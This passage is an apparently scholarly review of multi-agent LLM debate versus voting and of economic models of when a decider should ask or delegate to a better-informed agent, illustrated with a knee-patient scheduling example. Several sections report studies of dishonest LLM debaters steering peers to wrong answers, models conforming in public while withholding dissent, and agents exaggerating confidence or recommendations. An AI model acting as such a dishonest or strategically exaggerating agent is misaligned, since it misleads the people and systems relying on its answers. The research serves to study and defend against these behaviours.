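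Unlike the equal-weight rule, this procedure leaves open how far an agent should move. A copy may keep its answer, adopt another's or work out a third. It also sees the reasoning behind the other answers, so it can recheck the evidence, which averaging two credences doesn't involve. If models do this well, debate should beat any method that only counts their first answers.

### Debate against a plain vote

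*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a majority vote on the answers that agents gave before any discussion. It used five copies of a model and seven benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of everyday reasoning and judging which chatbot replies people prefer. The table gives the average share of correct answers for two small models when every agent saw all the others' answers.

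| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 0.721 | 0.620 |
| Vote without debate | 0.769 | 0.724 |
| Debate, 2 rounds | 0.738 | 0.693 |
| Debate, 3 rounds | 0.711 | 0.679 |
| Debate, 5 rounds | 0.705 | 0.676 |

Voting did better than debate for both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. After five rounds, the group of Qwen models did slightly worse than a single Qwen model working alone. Voting also took much less computation, since it needs five answers and a two-round debate needs fifteen.

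Qwen's two-round debate scored lower than the vote overall only because of arithmetic, where the debate scored 0.76 and the vote 0.99. On the other six benchmarks, the debate scored slightly higher, at 0.734 to the vote's 0.732, but after five rounds its score on those six was 0.711. Llama's two-round debates scored lower than the vote even without arithmetic. These results are good evidence that debate adds little to a vote for such models, but weaker evidence that a short debate lowers scores.

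Choi and colleagues also tried a version in which one central agent combined all the agents' answers in each round. With Qwen, this version scored 0.655 after two rounds, well below a single model, and got fewer than half of the arithmetic answers right.

### Why discussion can leave accuracy where it was

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues model each agent as something like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose an agent's urn holds three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back, so it is right with probability 0.6. It then looks at the answers of all five agents, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each.

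If k of the five answers are right, the urn now holds 3 + k right balls out of 10. On average k is 5 × 0.6 = 3, so the expected share of right balls is 6/10, the same as before. Five right answers would raise the share to 0.8 and one would lower it to 0.4, but these changes balance out on average. The same calculation applies to every later round. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value, and by the theorem, an agent's credence in the right answer is a martingale.

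A vote does better because it combines independent answers. If five agents are each right with probability 0.6, a majority of them is right with probability 0.68. With enough agents, the most common answer is almost certain to be right even if each agent is right only 40 per cent of the time, as long as each wrong answer is less common than the right one.

The theorem is about each agent's credence, so it doesn't directly explain the table, which is about the vote at the end of the debate. In the urn example, if the five agents exchange answers once and then vote, their majority is right with probability 0.67, slightly less than if they had voted immediately. This is because they have all added the same balls, so an unlucky first round misleads all five.

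The proof assumes that an agent's credence in the right answer equals the average credence of the agents it hears from. This holds for identical copies that all hear each other, but not for the patient's two agents, because A starts at 0.9 and B at 0.3. If each has an urn of ten balls and sees both answers, A's expected credence falls to 0.85 and B's rises to 0.35, but their average stays at 0.6. Choi and colleagues prove that in groups of unequal agents, a measure of the whole group's credence likewise stays constant on average.

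A more doubtful assumption is that an agent adds one ball for each answer, however good the argument that came with it. Agents in this model count opinions and ignore reasons, although the debate was meant to let them exchange reasons. The assumption fits the researchers' observation that the average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round. But it describes particular language models, and better ones might not behave that way.

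The same researchers also used the answer key to freeze an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose to 0.829, far above the vote. This figure overstates what debate could achieve, because an agent that reaches the right answer by luck keeps it too. In a version without the answer key, the researchers told agents to keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. Five-round debates reached 0.752, better than ordinary debate but worse than voting at the start.

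### When debate beats voting

A vote cannot find the right answer when only a minority holds it. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from these cases. Suppose a vote gets 70 questions out of 100 right. On 20 of the other 30, at least one agent had the right answer but was outvoted, and on the last 10 no agent had it. If debate leads the group to the right answer on 8 of the 20 and 1 of the 10, it gains 9 correct answers. If the group also switches to a wrong answer on 5 of the original 70, the net gain is 4. Debate therefore needs a correct minority and agents that can tell the minority is correct.

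The researchers compared debates among four agents with votes on 20 separate answers, treating the two methods as using the same amount of computing. Debate scored higher with both models they tested, at 74.8 per cent against 71.6 for Qwen3-4B and 60.1 against 58.2 for OLMo-3-7B. Most of Qwen3-4B's gain comes from one set of 60 questions on morality, where it scored 30 per cent with voting and 50 per cent with debate. Its average gain on the other seven tests was less than one point.

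Another of their experiments gives better evidence that reasons can matter. In debates where some agents had proposed the right answer and others a wrong one, they kept the proposals fixed and varied only the reasoning that one agent read. They removed every mention of which answer the reasoning supported. Correct reasoning moved the agent further towards the right answer than wrong reasoning of the same length, for both models and on both tests. An agent that only counted proposals would have responded to both kinds of reasoning in the same way.

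A model's age may affect whether debate improves its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found no upward trend in accuracy across rounds for Qwen2.5-3B, a relative of the model in the table above, but a lasting gain for the newer Qwen3-4B. They don't claim that debate is generally better than voting. On one mathematics test, groups of OLMo-3-7B models often included a correct minority but still did worse after debating. Later rounds also tend to remove the minority answers that a debate needs to improve on a vote.

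*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two changes to the procedure. The first is to generate more answers than there are agents and start the debate from the most varied selection, which makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer. The proof that this helps assumes that more variety never lowers the chance of success. That assumption may fail on easy questions, where selecting for variety discards repeated copies of the right answer.

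The second change is to have agents state their confidence from 0 to 10 and take each other's confidence into account. In the urn example, if three of the five answers are right and each confident agent's answer counts for two balls, the result depends on which agents are confident. If only the agents with right answers are confident, the share of right balls rises from 0.6 to 9/13, or about 0.69. If only those with wrong answers are, it falls to 6/12, or 0.5. Language models are often sure of wrong answers, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to report confidence that matched their accuracy and to use the scores they received from each other. They report that their methods consistently beat both ordinary debate and voting on six benchmarks. However, their agents were honest, and a dishonest agent could easily exaggerate its confidence.

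Another option is to debate only when it is likely to help. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) compare the martingale theorem with a rival theory from 2025, in which debate spreads a correct answer once one agent has found it. They consider the two compatible because the theorem covers symmetric groups, while the rival theory covers groups in which one answer is based on better information than the rest. In their system, a lead model answers alone, then consults other models one at a time only if the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer suggest that it was unsure. They report accuracy comparable to that of full debate at about 1.3 times the cost of running a single model. The lead model can move towards the others' views, but it keeps the right to decide and always gives the final answer.

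### Majorities that dissolve

The answer a debate produces can depend on when it stops. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, give an example in which three agents first answer 17, 17 and 13. A program that stopped at the first majority would return 17. After reading the others' reasoning, the first agent finds a mistake in its own, and the answers become 13, 17 and 13. The new majority is right, but the program could not have predicted the change in the first round.

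The researchers propose waiting until enough agents have given the same answer for several rounds in a row. If the rule requires two agents and two rounds, the change from 17 to 13 restarts the count, and the program returns 13 only after that answer has kept its majority for another round. The program can stop as soon as the condition holds, without waiting for slow agents. In their tests, this method made debates 1.2 to 20 times faster and kept accuracy within 2.5 per cent of that of the comparison methods.

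This makes the agreement more stable, but not more likely to be true. A group that gradually moves towards one stubborn agent's answer would also satisfy the rule once every agent had adopted it. The researchers prove that successive answers never get worse, but the proof assumes that an agent, after reading a set of solutions, always produces one at least as good as the best of them. If that were true, the five-round debates in the table would not have scored lower than the two-round ones.

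To check the assumption, Ruan and colleagues had a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, exchange solutions with a strong one, DeepSeek-R1. On a general knowledge test, the weak model changed its answer on 64 of 100 questions and its accuracy rose from 43 to 79 per cent. The strong model changed one answer and went from 62 to 63 per cent. On competition mathematics, the weak model rose from 3 to 54 per cent and the strong one from 70 to 72. The models did move in the right direction, but the weak model may have been copying the better one, and the experiment doesn't show what it would do with a fluent solution that was wrong.

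### Agreement in public and in private

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people often go along with a group that unanimously gives an obviously wrong answer. Language models do this too. When a model gives up a correct answer to join the majority, it may have been persuaded or may merely be repeating their answer.

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, tried to distinguish between these possibilities by looking inside the model. They used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia. To answer Madrid, a model must work out that the country is Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. They kept only questions the model answered correctly on its own. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again.

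Qwen3.5-4B switched to its peers' answer in 8 per cent of cases, Gemma-4-E4B in 25 per cent, Qwen3.6-27B in 39 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B in 90 per cent. A single peer rarely had any effect. The researchers decoded each model's internal activity at the moment it switched, to see which words it was close to producing. In the first three models, the country the model had first answered still ranked among the top 100 words more often than an unrelated country did. The difference was large for Qwen3.5-4B, at 0.85 on a scale where 0 means no difference, and between 0.2 and 0.25 for the other two.

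For Llama the difference was a negligible 0.03, but it rose to 0.25 when the researchers hid the model's earlier answer from it. With that answer hidden, all four models showed the effect. Qwen3.5-4B also gave in 89 per cent of the time instead of 8 per cent, so seeing its first answer had apparently kept it from changing its mind.

Ni and Zou claim only that these models still represent the original premise, not that they still believe it. A model could work out "Spain" afresh from the question while it writes "Rome". Even on this reading, three agents that all say "Rome" may not have made three judgements in favour of Rome, and anyone who counts them that way may overestimate how much the group agrees.

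Concealed disagreement also prevents a group from correcting itself. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, model a group in which almost everybody is wrong. An agent that disagrees with the majority repeats the majority's answer with probability c, the withholding rate. If it does so, it comes to accept that answer privately with probability a. If it speaks up instead, other agents may reconsider, and γ is the rate at which agents correct themselves minus the rate at which they go wrong. In each round, the correct minority is multiplied by

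1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ.

The minority grows if this factor is above 1, that is, if c is below γ / (γ + a). Suppose a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, so the threshold is about 0.55. If agents withhold 40 per cent of their disagreements, the factor is 1.16, and a correct minority of 10 per cent grows to 11.6 per cent in one round. If they withhold 70 per cent, the factor is 0.83 and the minority shrinks to 8.3 per cent. The threshold exists only if each agent sees at least three others, so it doesn't apply when agents A and B see only each other, because neither faces a majority.

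The researchers then tested nine language models on a task in which each agent holds some of the clues and the group needs all of them. After each round, they asked every agent the same question again in a separate conversation and told it that nobody would see the reply. Groups gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate rose above their own threshold. Telling agents to answer honestly lowered the rate, and telling them to value cohesion raised it.

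To find out whether withholding causes the loss, the researchers controlled how often agents withheld, using four models. When agents always withheld, discussion hardly helped. When they never withheld, only gpt-4o-mini did better, because the other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private.

Models that reason at length before answering withheld less information than other models, but they more readily accepted the majority's answer in private. When the researchers switched the reasoning off, groups of the same models gained more from discussion. This surprising result may depend on the format, since agents could share only a recommendation and at most one clue per round. In a debate without these limits, a model that reasons well might find more arguments for the minority's answer.

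### When one debater is dishonest

The agents described so far have all tried to find the right answer. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, studied groups with a member that tried to lead the others to a wrong one. Two copies of Llama-3.1-70B debated hard mathematics problems with a third member, which was another copy of Llama, an honest gpt-oss-120b, or a dishonest gpt-oss-120b. They counted a change of answer as harmful if the new answer was wrong, whether or not the old one had been right.

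With three identical models, 89 per cent of the changes of answer after the first exchange were harmful. The share fell to 35 per cent with an honest different model and was 90 per cent with a dishonest one. However, honest agents changed their answers 44 per cent of the time in the group with the dishonest model, compared with only 12 per cent among identical models. Harmful changes therefore rose from about 11 per cent of all opportunities to about 40 per cent. By the end of the debate, the honest members were right 42 per cent of the time among identical models, 71 per cent with the honest different model and 22 per cent with the dishonest one.

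An operator can use these figures to estimate when to admit a model it doesn't fully trust. If q is the probability that the newcomer is dishonest, admitting it gives an expected accuracy of (1 − q) × 71 + q × 22 per cent, which exceeds 42 per cent only when q is below 0.59. Nilayam and colleagues instead calculate a break-even point from the share of changes that were harmful. On that measure, the operator should admit the newcomer even if it is 98 per cent likely to be dishonest. Final accuracy is the better guide, because the other measure doesn't account for how many more answers the dishonest member changed.

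The same pattern appeared more weakly with other models. For gpt-4.1, the harmful share was 74 per cent among identical models, 59 per cent with an honest different model and 76 per cent with a dishonest one. For a group of very small models on school mathematics, the shares were 84, 75 and 87 per cent respectively.

The researchers also tested how an honest outsider affects a group with one dishonest Llama. They took the questions that every honest member had answered correctly at the start and counted those that at least one honest member got wrong by the end. The share was 14 per cent when all three Llamas were honest and 31 per cent when one was dishonest. It fell to 6 per cent when gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the two remaining honest Llamas.

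It isn't clear how much of this protection comes from having a different model and how much from having a better one. After the replacement, gpt-oss-120b is one of the two honest members whose answers count, so the 6 per cent doesn't measure how well the Llamas alone resisted. Using an honest model that was different but no stronger would separate the two effects more cleanly. The distinction may not matter to an operator who only wants the group to be right.

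Another defence is to train the honest agents to resist dishonest ones. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, ran debates on difficult multiple-choice questions among three honest copies of Qwen3.5-9B and one dishonest member. The honest agents were right 68.9 per cent of the time without the dishonest member and 25.4 per cent with it. Three existing methods of filtering messages raised this to between 32 and 46 per cent. The researchers then trained the honest agents to prefer the answers they would have given in a debate without the dishonest member. After this training, the honest agents were right 68.8 per cent of the time with the dishonest member present.

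This in effect trains agents to be more steadfast, but they showed no sign of ignoring good advice in debates without a dishonest member, where their accuracy rose slightly, to 71.3 per cent. The training also protected them against a different dishonest persuader from earlier work. But Ju and colleagues never let the dishonest member adapt to the trained agents, and they tested only one such member at a time. They also did not include an honest model that knew more than the others, so the trained agents might learn less from such a model than untrained agents would.

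### Stronger models

Most of these experiments used models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, which is small or middling by the standards of 2026. The clearest evidence on larger models suggests that the gap between debate and voting narrows. When Choi and colleagues repeated two of their tests with Qwen2.5-32B, five rounds of debate scored 0.937 on school mathematics and voting scored 0.943. On a test of everyday reasoning, debate scored 0.860 and voting 0.867. Debate did no real harm in these tests, but it didn't improve on voting either, so there was no reason to run the extra rounds.

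Stronger models may change their answers less often. DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed its answers in the exchanges with Llama, and gpt-4.1 lost far fewer correct answers than Llama-3.1-70B did when a copy of itself turned dishonest. This resistance depends on the subject. A dishonest copy raised gpt-4.1's losses only from 8.7 to 9.1 per cent on the hard mathematics problems, but from 0.4 to 7.3 per cent on a set of science problems.

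Larger models are not always more resistant either. In the Sagrada Familia experiment, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen gave in far more often than the 4-billion-parameter one, although the two come from different releases and faced different questions. A stronger dishonest member could also be more persuasive. Neither study of dishonest debaters tested a current flagship model against them, so the figures above are a poor guide to how one would fare.

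### Questions of value

All these experiments used questions with known answers, so agreement could be checked against the right answer, which isn't possible when the disagreement is about values. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) studies a disagreement about values in an outpatient clinic, with language models playing the people who handle intake, provide care and draw up the schedule. Each agent rated the importance of patients' waiting time, staff idle time and staff overtime from 1 to 9. The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds, in which they exchanged either ratings alone or ratings with arguments.

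The agents began with different priorities that suited their roles. Discussion could erase or even reverse those differences, and could make the ratings less responsive to conditions at the clinic. A fixed averaging formula preserved the differences between roles without further calls to the model.

A group loses nothing when a member drops a mistaken factual view, but when agents disagree about values, their differences may be what the operator wanted to know. Suppose one agent rates the importance of waiting time at 9 and overtime at 3, a second rates them the other way round, and they talk until both rate each at 6. The operator now sees the same figures as if both agents had always thought the two mattered equally. If they had, an even compromise would suit everyone. But here patients and staff are in conflict, and a manager might prefer to settle that openly, or to divide the decisions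 so that patients' wishes decide some days and staff's wishes decide others.

The agreed figures may not be a compromise. Boresta and colleagues cite earlier simulations of political debates in which agents drifted from their assigned roles towards the model's default position. If every agent at the clinic runs on the same model, the figures they agree on after a long discussion may reflect that model more than the patients or staff.

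The researchers didn't compare the agents' first ratings with the views of real patients and staff. In a related test, agents chose between two ways of running an emergency department, and their choices depended largely on which option came first. An operator who uses such agents should therefore check the first ratings with the people the agents represent, and keep a record of those ratings. The agents can still debate the facts, such as how long patients would wait under each schedule.

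## Asking the better-informed agent or letting it decide

The agent that has to decide a question and the agent that knows most about it may want slightly different things. Economists have studied two options for the decider. It can ask the informed agent and then choose for itself, which is a form of conciliation because the decider revises its opinion in response to the report. Or it can delegate the decision to the informed agent.

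Suppose B sets the length of the knee patient's physiotherapy sessions. B considers every length from 0 to 60 minutes equally likely to be best for her. A has monitored her knee and knows the best length exactly. But A's operator rewards quick recoveries, so A wants each session to last 6 minutes longer than is best, and B knows this. Each agent's loss is the square of the gap between the actual length and the length it wants, so a gap of 10 minutes is four times as bad as a gap of 5.

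### Why the report becomes vague

If B believed whatever A said, A would add 6 minutes to the best length. B would expect this and subtract 6, so A would add 12, B would subtract 12, and so on. No exact figure would be credible. Economists call such messages cheap talk, because A gives up nothing to send them and B cannot check them.

A can still tell B something by being vague. Suppose A says "short" when the best length is under 18 minutes and "long" otherwise. B responds to "short" with 9 minutes and to "long" with 39, the midpoints of the two intervals. If the best length is exactly 18 minutes, A wants 24, which is 15 minutes from both 9 and 39. A prefers 9 when the best length is shorter than 18 minutes and 39 when it is longer, so A has no reason to misuse either word.

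*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that, under standard assumptions, the informed agent in every equilibrium in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identified errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gave a correct proof.

The difference in aims limits the number of intervals. At the boundary between an interval of length x and a longer one of length y, B's two possible choices lie x/2 below the boundary and y/2 above it, so their midpoint is (y − x)/4 above it. A is indifferent between the two choices only if this distance equals the extra time A wants, so each interval must be longer than the one before by four times the difference in aims. With a difference of 6 minutes, each interval is 24 minutes longer than the last. Three intervals would need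 more than 0 + 24 + 48 = 72 minutes, which doesn't fit into an hour, so A can use only two words.

B could also ignore everything A says, and A would then have no reason to choose its words carefully. This arrangement is stable too, but it wastes A's knowledge. Crawford and Sobel found that, under some further assumptions, before A learns the truth both agents expect to do best with as many intervals as possible.

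### What each option costs

Let the best length lie between 0 and 1 hour, and let b, the difference in aims, be 0.1 hours. If B knows only that the best length lies in an interval of length x and chooses the midpoint, the average squared error is x²/12. The best length falls in that interval with probability x, so the interval adds x³/12 to the expected squared error. For intervals of 0.3 and 0.7, asking gives B an expected squared error of (0.027 + 0.343) / 12, or about 0.031. If A decides instead, every session is 0.1 hours too long, and the squared error is 0.1² = 0.010.

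If A wants an extra 18 minutes, b is 0.3. A second interval would have to be 72 minutes longer than the first, so there is only one interval and B learns nothing by asking. B then chooses 30 minutes, with a loss of 1/12 (about 0.083). Delegating gives a larger loss, 0.3² = 0.090, so B should keep the decision.

| Difference in aims (b) | Intervals A can report | Cost of asking | Cost of delegating |
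|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (1.2 minutes) | 5 | 0.0065 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 (6 minutes) | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 (12 minutes) | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 (18 minutes) | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Asking and delegating lead to the same loss when b² = 1/12, which gives b ≈ 0.29, or about 17 minutes. For any smaller b, delegating leads to a smaller loss. When b is small, the loss is roughly b/3 from asking and b² from delegating, so halving the difference in aims halves the loss from asking but quarters the loss from delegating.

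Dessein (2002) concluded in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a decider should delegate unless the conflict is large relative to its own uncertainty. For example, if B already knew that the best length was between 25 and 35 minutes, the crossover would fall to 10/√12, or about 2.9 minutes, and B should no longer let A add 6 minutes.

### Keeping some control

Delegation works only if an operator or the software stops B from reversing A's decision. When A sets a session of 40 minutes, B can infer that 34 would be best and will want to shorten it. If B can do so, A's choice is only cheap talk, and the vagueness returns.

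A veto causes similar trouble. Suppose A proposes a length and B can replace it with a default of 30 minutes. If A always proposed what it wanted, B could infer from a proposal of 39 that 33 was best, and would reject it because 30 is closer to 33. So when A wants 39, it proposes 43, 4 minutes more than it wants, rather than accept a default that is 9 minutes less. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the decider worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

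A fixed limit can work better. When b is 0.3, B could let A choose any length up to 42 minutes. If the best length is under 24 minutes, A adds its 18 minutes, for a loss of 0.09. Otherwise A chooses 42 minutes, the average of the best lengths from 24 to 60. The expected loss is 0.054, well below that of either asking or full delegation.

B could also delegate to a third agent whose aims lie between its own and A's, which Dessein found to be best in some cases. Suppose C wants an extra 9 minutes and decides after asking A. Because C's aims are closer to A's than B's are, A can tell C whether the best length is above or below 12 minutes, although it could tell B nothing. B loses about 0.043 from the remaining uncertainty and 0.0225 from C's extra 9 minutes, or about 0.066 in total.

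These calculations assume that the decision is a matter of degree. The case for delegating is weaker when the answer is yes or no, as in the dispute over moving physiotherapy to the evening. Suppose the value of the move to the patient could be anything from −1 to 1, and A recommends it whenever the value is above −0.2. The moves A recommends have an average value of 0.4 and the others have an average value of −0.6, so B should follow A's advice either way, and asking gives the same result as delegating. If B knows something that A doesn't, such as that the evening therapist is a trainee, B does better by asking, because it can disregard the advice when necessary.

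### When the agents disagree about the facts

A might want longer sessions because it believes they work better, not because its operator rewards them. In *Disagreement and the Allocation of Control*, neither side has private information, so B would learn nothing by asking A, and only the choice of who decides matters. Van den Steen concludes that income and control of a project should go to the same person in this case, because people who control a project think better of its decisions and so value its income more.

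Suppose that in the original dispute over evening sessions, where A's credence is 0.9 and B's is 0.3, the agents' operators award one point in total for a correct decision. If A decides, the point is worth 0.9 to A or 0.3 to B, given what each believes. Splitting it equally is then worth 0.45 to A and 0.15 to B, or 0.6 in total, compared with 0.9 if A takes all of it. If B decides and takes the whole point, it is worth 0.7 to B. By this measure A should get both the decision and the credit. But the measure depends on the agents' own beliefs, so the more confident agent gets both even if it is wrong about the patient.

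In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) also let the adviser look for evidence. The adviser and the decider want the same thing but start from different estimates. The adviser chooses how hard to investigate and can then disclose or withhold what it finds, but can't falsify it.

Suppose B chooses the length of a session. B estimates that the best length is 30 minutes and A estimates 40, each with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. A can run a trial whose result has an error of the same size, so each agent would then average its estimate with the result. If the trial points to 20 minutes, B would choose 25 and A would want 30. B will choose 30 if it hears nothing, which is what A wants, so A keeps quiet. If the trial points to 4 minutes, B would choose 17 and A would want 22. In A's view, silence would leave the session 8 minutes too long and disclosure would leave it only 5 minutes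 too short, so A discloses. A therefore hides evidence that is mildly unfavourable to its opinion but reveals evidence that is strongly unfavourable.

Once B expects this, it treats silence as a sign that shorter sessions would be better, which gives A a further reason to look for evidence it can show. Che and Kartik call the effect prejudice, although B is reasoning correctly.

The disagreement also makes A investigate harder, even if B would see every result. An agent that shared B's estimate would expect a trial to reduce its average squared error from 100 to 50, a gain of 50. A expects that gain too, but it also expects the trial to move B towards its view, narrowing the gap between the lengths they favour from 10 minutes to 5. That adds 10² − 5² = 75 to A's expected gain. If A had the right to decide, it would have nobody to persuade and would gain only 50. Delegating a decision to an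 adviser can therefore make it investigate less, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's model delegation encourages the adviser to gather information.

An agent that merely preferred longer sessions would not have this motive, because it would expect to want the same extra minutes after the trial as before. But a preference can strengthen or weaken the motive of an agent that holds a different opinion. If A also wanted an extra 5 minutes for its own reasons, its gain from the trial would rise from 125 to 175. If it wanted 5 minutes less, its gain would fall to 75. Che and Kartik call the first kind of adviser a zealot and the second a sceptic.

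"Opinions as Incentives" (Che and Kartik, 2009) finds that a decider does best with an adviser whose opinion differs at least slightly from its own. When the difference is small, the adviser withholds almost nothing but puts in noticeably more effort. The result depends on effort being costly to the adviser and hard for the decider to observe. An operator that can instruct an AI agent to run a trial, and confirm that it did, has less need of an adviser whose opinion differs.

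Che and Kartik also assume that the agents know each other's starting opinions. If B doesn't know A's, it can't tell how much evidence led A to a credence of 0.9. A may have started at 0.5 and found strong evidence, or started at 0.9 and found none. Sethi and Yildiz show in *Public Disagreement* that when people's starting opinions are independent of each other and not observable, deliberation never reveals some of their private information. In large groups, communication breaks down completely. AI agents could avoid part of this problem by recording their opinions before they look at the evidence and sharing that record.

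### Two decisions that have to fit together

So far B has had only one decision to give away. In 2008 Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek studied a company with two divisions, whose decisions have to suit local conditions and fit each other. Each manager knows only their own division's conditions. The managers can talk to each other and then decide separately, or report to headquarters, which decides for both.

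For example, A might set the time of the patient's painkillers while B sets the time of her session. Each agent learns privately that its own appointment should move by an hour, with earlier and later equally probable. The patient's loss is the squared error in each appointment, plus twice the squared difference between the two shifts, all measured in hours. A hospital office that didn't know which way either appointment should move would leave both alone, for a loss of 2. Two agents that wanted only to minimize her total loss but couldn't talk would each move their appointment 20 minutes in the right direction, for an average loss of 1.33. A fully informed office could reduce the average to 0.8, but two agents with that same aim could do so without the office if they told each other what they knew.

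Suppose instead that each agent cares only about the error in its own appointment and half of the loss from poor coordination. Even then, if each knew the other's conditions, deciding separately would produce an average loss of 0.89. The office could still achieve 0.8, but only if both reported honestly. If shifts of other sizes are possible, A can reduce its own loss by exaggerating. When A needs to move an hour later and B an hour earlier, honest reports lead the office to move A's appointment only 12 minutes later. If A claims to need two hours, the office moves it 48 minutes later, which halves A's loss but increases B's.

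Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek found that a greater need for coordination leads managers to share better information with each other but worse information with headquarters. As a result, letting managers decide separately works better if their aims are close enough, however important coordination is. Letting headquarters decide works better when each manager cares mainly about their own division and coordination matters enough. Spillovers can make a partition fail, as noted earlier, but a central decider may get worse information than the agents it replaces.

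Deimen (2023) considers two divisions that may differ in importance and in what they know. It is often best for headquarters to decide when both matter about equally to it. When one matters more, it can be better to let that division decide for both. But the less important division may be the better choice if it has more and better information. A might therefore set both times if the painkiller schedule matters most, or B might if it has much better information about when the patient can attend.

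### Reports that B can check

The calculations in favour of delegating assume that B can't check what A says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold evidence but can't lie about it. AI agents may be closer to the second case, because an operator can require them to share test results or logs along with their conclusions.

If B knows that A has a record showing the best session length, A can't gain by withholding it. Since A wants long sessions, B would suspect that a silent A was hiding a short best length. A would therefore show any record that pointed to a longer session than B would otherwise choose. B would then expect a withheld record to show an even shorter length, and the same reasoning repeats until B takes silence to mean a best length of 0. A therefore discloses everything, so B loses nothing by asking but still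 loses 0.010 by delegating. This argument fails if A may have no record, because B then can't tell whether A is withholding a record or found nothing.

Repetition can help when knowledge is difficult to check, such as a judgement A has formed over weeks of watching the patient. Suppose A advises on hundreds of similar patients, and B knows that their best session lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 60 minutes. B can require A's recommendations to be spread the same way. If A adds minutes for one patient, it must take them away from another, and its total loss is smallest when it gives the longest sessions to the patients who need them most. A then does best by reporting accurately, although it still wants longer sessions for everybody. The method depends on B knowing the true spread, so it would fail if, for example, A's patients had unusually serious injuries that B didn't know about.

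### Aims that B does not know

B also needs to know how far A's aims differ from its own, and this may be harder to find out about an AI system than about an employee. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that companies using commercial models adopt value judgements that the vendor built in, and that they can neither see nor renegotiate these judgements. He compared Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, which teaches a model to follow values chosen by its developer. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. The commercial models he tested were at least as rigid. Training also changed which stakeholders Llama favoured when it had to rank them.

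Some of the scenarios concerned physical safety and honesty, where an operator may want a system to be rigid. But a company that can't see these priorities can't easily estimate b.

B needs more than a best guess for b to decide whether to delegate. Suppose B thinks that A is equally likely to want exactly what B wants or to want an extra 30 minutes. The expected loss from delegating is half of 0.5², or 0.125, which is more than the 0.083 that B would lose by ignoring A altogether. If B used only the average difference of 15 minutes, it would delegate, because 15 is below the crossover of 17. Squaring the losses makes a large difference count for more than its probability suggests, so uncertainty about an agent's aims is itself a reason to keep the decision.

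Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a middle course in which an organisation takes a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from a method it has already validated. The organisation adjusts the AI's weight as evidence about the AI's reliability comes in, and doesn't treat the AI's stated confidence as a reason to trust it. In Dixon's simulations, this policy scored higher than five simpler ones when the AI was fragile, improving or reliably good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler policy that moved straight back towards the validated method scored higher. The scores measure how well each policy met objectives that Dixon chose, so they are weaker evidence than results from real organisations would be.

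A strategic agent can exaggerate to offset its weight, as it can when credences are averaged. Dixon's policy would guard against this only if the organisation checked A's recommendations against what turned out to be best for patients, and lowered A's weight when the recommendations were consistently too long.

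## Two agents with a domain each: Sen's paradox of rights

An agent that makes a decision alone has no reason to exaggerate its view, because nobody will average or discount its choice. Suppose A chooses the strength of the knee patient's painkillers and B chooses the time of her physiotherapy session. If A thinks the strong painkiller is best whether the session is in the morning or the evening, A should choose it. Choosing anything else would give her a painkiller that A thinks is worse, without changing the time of the session.

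This works because A's opinion about painkillers doesn't depend on the time of the session. Economists call such preferences separable. In *Decomposability and Strategy-proofness in Multidimensional Models* (Chatterji and Zeng, 2023), an agent has separable preferences if it has a ranking of the options for each decision and, of any two complete plans that differ in only one decision, prefers the plan with the higher-ranked option. The condition can fail when a club recruits members. A member may want one recruit but not two, so whether they want the second candidate depends on whether the first gets in.

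### Strategy-proof rules for several decisions

Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou studied groups that answer several yes-or-no questions, such as whether to admit each candidate. In 1991 they proved that if voters can have any separable preferences and every combination of answers is possible, a rule is strategy-proof only if it settles each question separately, using a fixed list of the groups whose support is enough for a yes. Adding a supporter must never turn a yes into a no.

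For A and B there are four such lists per question. A's support may be enough, B's may be enough, either's may be enough, or both may be required. Two questions therefore allow 4 × 4 = 16 strategy-proof rules. Only two of them let each agent decide one question, and another requires both agents to consent to everything.

There are fewer possible rules when each decision has three or more options. Le Breton and Sen (1999), in *Separable Preferences, Strategyproofness, and Decomposability*, showed that if agents have strict, separable preferences and these are varied enough, every strategy-proof rule is decomposable. With two decisions, this means that

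f(A, B) = (f¹(A¹, B¹), f²(A², B²)),

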